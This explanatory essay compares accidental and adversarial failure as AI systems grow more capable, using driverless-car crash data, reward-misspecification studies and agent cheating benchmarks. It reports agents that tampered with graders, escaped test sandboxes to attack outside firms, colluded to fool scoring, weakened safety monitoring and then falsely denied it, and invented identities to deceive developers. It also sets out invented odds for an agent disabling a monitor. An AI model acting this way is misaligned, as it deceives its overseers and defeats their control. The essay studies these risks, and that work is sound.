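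Waymo's researchers estimated the expected figures from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They also assumed that 32% of injury crashes with human drivers are not reported to the police, and raised the figures to account for this. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 63 pedestrian crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89%.

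A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a more independent study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. That study covers a broader set of crashes than Waymo's injury figures, so the two percentages measure different things.

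One objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Insurance data partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't yet be compared with them alone.

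Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results may not hold elsewhere. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and it doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes, and estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injuries. Empty cars can't explain the result for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

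The companies write the crash reports that NHTSA collects. Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco crash didn't mention that its taxi had dragged the woman. Jang used a language model to read such reports, and its output often repeated the company's framing. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model's output matched the data in only seven. Slanted reports probably distort explanations of crashes more than injury counts, since hospitals and police often know about injuries too.

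Only a few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo's low rate is no evidence that cars from Tesla or any other company are equally safe.

### Injuries in 2026

In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB was also investigating. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before the impact, and the child reportedly had minor injuries (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026). If those speeds are right, braking removed nearly nine tenths of the car's kinetic energy. Whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school is a question of caution more than detection, like the question about accelerating towards a crosswalk.

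In three other cases that summer, another vehicle hit the person first:

- *Los Angeles, July.* A driver critically injured a woman who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).
- *Miami Beach, July.* A car making a U-turn seriously injured a cyclist and threw the bicycle against a stationary Waymo. The company's account appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.
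- *Dallas, August.* A man died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

These cases show that people do get thrown from one vehicle's path into another's, which makes it harder to dismiss the San Francisco crash as a freak event. They reveal little about how well Waymo's cars recognize people. If Waymo's cars had Cruise's defect, and Cruise's estimate of its frequency were right, the defect would have caused between 3 and 27 dangerous collisions over 271 million miles.

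### Whether better models of people reduce the harm

The record of driverless cars is evidence against the idea that ignorance of humans prevents harm. Uber's software could have stopped the car if it had represented Herzberg as a person crossing the road. Cruise's taxi moved because its software did not accurately represent the woman underneath the car. The cars with by far the longest published record represent people in considerable detail, and they injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do.

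But that last comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing about people. Human drivers understand pedestrians better than any car does and still hit more of them, but they also drink, get tired and look at their phones. Waymo's advantage may come largely from constant attention, sensors on all sides and cautious driving. A direct test would be to run the same car in simulation with and without its predictions about people.

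In Jang's comparison of crash types, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Turning safely requires judging what someone else is about to do, so good predictions may explain the difference. Driverless cars could also just be waiting for bigger gaps, and the result depends partly on how a language model classified the crashes.

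Some of the remedies required little or no understanding of people. Uber's software now keeps an object's earlier positions, whatever the object is. Cruise's taxi braked before the impact because its software detected something in the road ahead, although it was no longer tracking a pedestrian there. These safeguards still work when recognition fails, but they also respond to plastic bags and steam, and Uber delayed its emergency braking because of false alarms like these. A car that recognizes people more reliably can be cautious around them without braking for everything else.

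The knowledge that helps a car is also fairly shallow. It includes how fast people walk, that they sometimes cross in the wrong places, and that a person who disappears from view is probably still nearby. Predictions about pedestrians would be of little use for misleading a safety inspector, so this is not the knowledge that worries Kumar and Garrabrant most. A car could have a detailed model of where people go without having any model of how its auditors think.

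### From cars to open-ended goals

A driverless car uses its knowledge of people to avoid hitting them because its designers built it to do so. The indifferent factory designer could use the same knowledge against workers, for example to keep emergency stops out of their reach. Crash records cover only systems built to avoid hitting people, so they can't show whether better models of people make indifferent systems safer.

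A taxi also has a limited task, with no use for ever more land or energy. None of the investigations found that a car had searched for a way around people's safeguards, so these failures were accidental. That includes the school-bus incidents that continued after Waymo's fix, which an incomplete repair is enough to explain. These failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often adversarial ones would occur.

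Crash statistics also cover only harm that is quick, physical and easy to trace to a vehicle. They would not include damage that might take years to appear, such as that from the factory designer's solvent vent.

Even for sudden disasters, a long record provides limited reassurance. If a type of event has never happened in 271 million miles, its average rate could still be as high as once every 90 million miles without making that record very surprising. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but thousands of cars can run the same software, so one faulty update could affect them all on the same day.

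Companies and regulators have made driverless cars safer partly by studying crashes and correcting the software. Cruise identified the defect in its cars after one woman was severely injured, when it could still park the rest of its fleet. An agent with an open-ended goal and enough power might do irreversible damage the first time it fails, before anyone can study its failures and correct it.

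## Measurements of how accidental and adversarial failure change with capability

Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the total harm a technology causes also depends on how much people use it and how much damage each failure does. Adversarial failures may change differently with capability, because they do little damage until a system can get past the checks it faces.

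### Falling rates and growing use

Accidental harm is the product of three quantities:

accidental harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of tasks systems carry out, the failure rate is the share of those tasks that fail, and severity is the average damage per failure. The table uses invented numbers for AI agents that do office work.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
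| Tasks | 1 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average damage per failure | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total damage | $1 million | $10 million |

The later agents fail a tenth as often, but people use them a hundred times as much, so total damage rises tenfold. The agents also complete about a hundred times as many tasks, so the later year isn't necessarily worse overall. But people tend to trust reliable systems with more important work. If that made the average failure ten times as costly, total damage would reach $100 million.

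For adversarial harm, suppose that an agent can switch off a monitor only by getting ten steps right in a row, that one mistake stops it, and that the steps are independent. These numbers are invented too.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, the agent becomes about twice as good at each step but more than 900 times as likely to succeed overall. If agents made 100 attempts a year throughout, people would see almost no successes at first and about 90 a year at the end.

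Engineers can respond by adding steps. Doubling the number from 10 to 20 would cut a 35% chance of success to 12%, but a 90% chance only to 82%. Failed attempts also give people some warning, if somebody notices them.

### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

Accidental failures don't always become rarer as agents improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on slightly wrong rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They also tracked how well the agents did on the intended goal. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

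In one traffic simulation, a program controls a car joining a motorway. The intended goal is a short average journey time, but the program is rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks learned to stop the car on the slip road.

Suppose 20 cars have to cover one kilometre. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while its passengers wait ten minutes. Staying put therefore raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75 metres per second but lengthens the average journey from 50 to 68 seconds.

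Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards. With five of them, larger networks did worse on the intended goal, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly at a certain size. Larger networks did worse with only one of the four rewards that included the right things but weighted them wrongly, compared with four of the five that substituted one goal for another, ignored part of the goal or measured it in only one place.

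More capability sometimes improved results despite the flawed reward. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew more skilfully and scored higher in the game as their networks grew.

The motorway failure was accidental, because the program didn't have to overcome any defences. It found a better way to raise its reward, which didn't take the stranded passengers into account. Its only inputs were the positions and speeds of cars, so it is one of the few measured systems that are nearly human-blind. A weak agent may leave people unharmed only because it hasn't found the option that hurts them. But the experimenters chose rewards with known flaws, so their results don't show how often real objectives have such flaws.

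Thorstad is more optimistic about a related problem, in which an agent learns a goal that only correlated with success in training. One agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such mistakes become rarer and smaller as systems become more capable and encounter more varied situations. Like his other reassurances, this argument applies better to language models than to a factory-designing system trained in simulations without people.

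### Random and systematic errors

Stronger systems might fail in the same way every time, like an agent that pursues the wrong goal, or unpredictably, like a careless worker. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by splitting a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around their average. Suppose the owners of a factory want a solvent vent exactly 100 metres from a school, and run each of two designers three times.

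| | Distances chosen | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A | 58, 60 and 62 m | 60 m | 1,600 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Designer B | 60, 100 and 140 m | 100 m | 0 | 1,067 | 100% |

Designer A is consistently wrong, while designer B is right on average but unreliable. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. They measured it in models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini by repeating each science question, programming task and safety question, usually at least 30 times.

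The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was random. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so larger networks improved more at identifying the goal than at pursuing it consistently.

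Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is some evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would carry out one bad plan without error. However, the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The random share of error can also rise while the amount of random error falls. If bias² falls from 60 to 8 and variance from 40 to 12, the random share rises from 40% to 60%, but random error falls by more than two thirds.

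Whether an error is random or systematic doesn't determine whether the failure is accidental or adversarial. Designer A may put every vent too close to the school, a systematic error, even though nothing in it selects for harm or for deceiving an inspector. An agent that tampers with its test in one run out of 30 fails unpredictably, but the tampering is adversarial.

The conclusion also depends on the objective being right. Hägele and colleagues think the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that if an objective is flawed, the flaw would account for most of the error in more capable models, because those models would eliminate the rest. For example, a perfect designer trying to shorten the duct would put the vent beside the school every time, whereas a weak one might sometimes put it elsewhere. Their reassurance therefore doesn't apply to a system whose objective leaves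 people out.

### How often agents cheat

Tests of cheating come closer to measuring adversarial failure. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The fuller ranking below comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

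| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact rates are uncertain, and the data for Opus 5.5 are compatible with anything from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

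The tests count both adversarial failures and some accidental ones as cheating. One example is tampering with the program that scores a task, which is adversarial. In another, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using, which looks like a side effect.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked in AISI's own tests of hacking skill tried to cheat at least some of the time. There was no clear trend in how often models cheated as capability increased. AISI thinks a developer's training methods affect cheating a great deal, not just a model's capability. It adds that cheating could become more damaging even if its rate stays the same, because stronger models may find methods that are harder to detect. The same thing happens in the invented example of the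 monitor, where agents always try equally often but succeed more and more.

One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the setup. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system. Failed attempts like this one warn people, but they depend on a model being capable enough to try and not yet capable enough to succeed.

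AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards off, attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated hacking tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It also invented fake identities to deceive software developers, which takes considerable knowledge about people. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking. These results don't conflict, because they come from different versions in different tests, but they show that a low rate of everyday cheating can't replace a measurement of rarer and more dangerous behaviour.

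Cheating rates measured on single agents may also underestimate cheating in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

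Exposure and failure rate are therefore not independent. If more agents work together, each is more likely to see a trick that works, so the failure rate can rise with exposure. Many failures may also happen at once, as with cars that run the same software.

### Cases from real use

According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six of them in September, its first under a new disclosure policy.

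Some OpenAI cases are clearly adversarial. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The agents defeated the barriers because the barriers kept them from getting a higher score.

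Cases involving financial, medical or government data are harder to classify without knowing how the agent got access to the data. The failure was adversarial if the agent worked around an access control to finish its task, even if its objective had nothing to do with the people in the records. It was accidental if the agent found the data unprotected and didn't recognize that it was off limits.

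OpenAI described two more ambiguous cases on 20 October, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Misreading an instruction would be an accident, but the false denial looks like an attempt to evade the people checking.

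These 19 cases can't show whether such failures are becoming more common. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the count leaves out tasks that went well. Better detection would also raise the count. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, which could by itself produce more reports.

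Ordinary users mostly complain about accidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. About 43% involve overeager agents that did more than the user wanted, and 17% involve destructive actions. Only 6% involve reward hacking, where the agent exploited flaws in how its work was scored, and 1.2% involve tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and 79% describe negligible or minor damage.

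They are also biased towards failures that users can see. A user will probably notice and complain if an agent deletes their files, but may never find out if it fakes a test result. So the collection is good evidence that accidents are common, but we can't infer much from it about whether adversarial failures are rare.

### When people can't learn from accidents

AI developers also learn from failures, as the makers of driverless cars do. In 2026, incidents with a new long-running model led OpenAI to pause the model's internal use. OpenAI turned the failures into tests and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This approach works when the failure is visible and small enough for people to survive, and when there is still time to prevent the next one.

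A flaw that causes slow harm can be repeated many times before anyone detects it. Suppose the factory designer's first factory has a vent beside a school, and the fumes cause an illness that takes ten years to appear. If the owners build one factory in the first year and double the number they build each year, they will have built 1,023 after ten years. All of them could have the same flaw by the time the first child is diagnosed. Meanwhile, the designer might have become much better at avoiding faults that show up in the first week.

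Failures that cause great harm can be too rare to appear in the accident record. In the invented example of office agents, 10,000 failures a year cause $10 million of damage. Suppose that one failure in 100,000 causes $10 billion of damage. That would happen about once in ten years and add an average of $1 billion a year, a hundred times the damage from all the ordinary failures. In nine years out of ten, the record would show no sign of it. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found raise a similar problem, because the record of a smaller network gives little warning of what a larger one will do.

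Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to a question reduces random error because the mistakes partly cancel out. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because its first action has already changed the situation. For example, a company can compare 30 designs for a dam, but it can't undo the harm from flooding the valley and try again.

Adversarial failures can also go uncorrected because they stay hidden. OpenAI had rated two of the four cases it disclosed in October as critical, yet Forlini reports that the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models often failed to admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A company that corrects only the failures it finds will gradually be left with those it can't find. By contrast, the accidents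 that go uncorrected are mostly rare or slow, and nothing in the system makes them harder to detect.

### Extrapolating to systems that don't know about people

All the language models in these studies learned from human writing, so their results don't show how a human-blind system would fail as it became more capable. Only Pan and colleagues' agents come close to such a system, and they were small networks with narrow tasks. Any prediction about a human-blind system with broad abilities in science and engineering is therefore an extrapolation.

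An optimizer that didn't know about humans would probably make fewer technical errors as it became more capable, as other systems do. Its harm by omission might not become rarer, because learning more about metals and chemistry wouldn't teach it that people dislike being poisoned. Its adversarial failures would start from a lower level, since it couldn't invent an identity to deceive a developer, but it would also be harder to keep ignorant as it became more capable.

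In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant about AI that works only on science and engineering, Shah said he thought such a system would be less risky than one trained with human oversight if it were somewhat smarter than people, because it would know too little about its makers to turn on them successfully. But he was far more frightened of it at much higher levels of intelligence. If it had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them very quickly and act against them. He thought one could at least hope that a system trained under human oversight was really trying to help.

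On this view, harm by manipulation could stay close to zero for a long time and then rise within days. Nobody has measured how quickly a capable system could cause that rise. The factory designer with its log of halts needs about five weeks, but a system that searched for information could be much faster.

The argument depends on the system having goals beyond its assigned problems. Shah thought this was reasonable to worry about, but perhaps not to assume.

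Garrabrant replied that he hoped to use such a system only for a limited purpose and then stop. He accepted that the work would eventually have to involve human values. Shah didn't object to postponing that problem.

Whether keeping a system ignorant of humans can work depends on how much the system could achieve before it became too capable for people to rely on its ignorance. Garrabrant's example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan brains, so that simulated people could work on the remaining questions. He thought this might require intelligence far beyond the level at which Shah considered the approach safer. A more modest use, such as designing a cheap and reliable brain scanner, might be possible below that level. The owners would then have to stop improving a system that had just proved extremely useful and had shown no sign of the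 danger.
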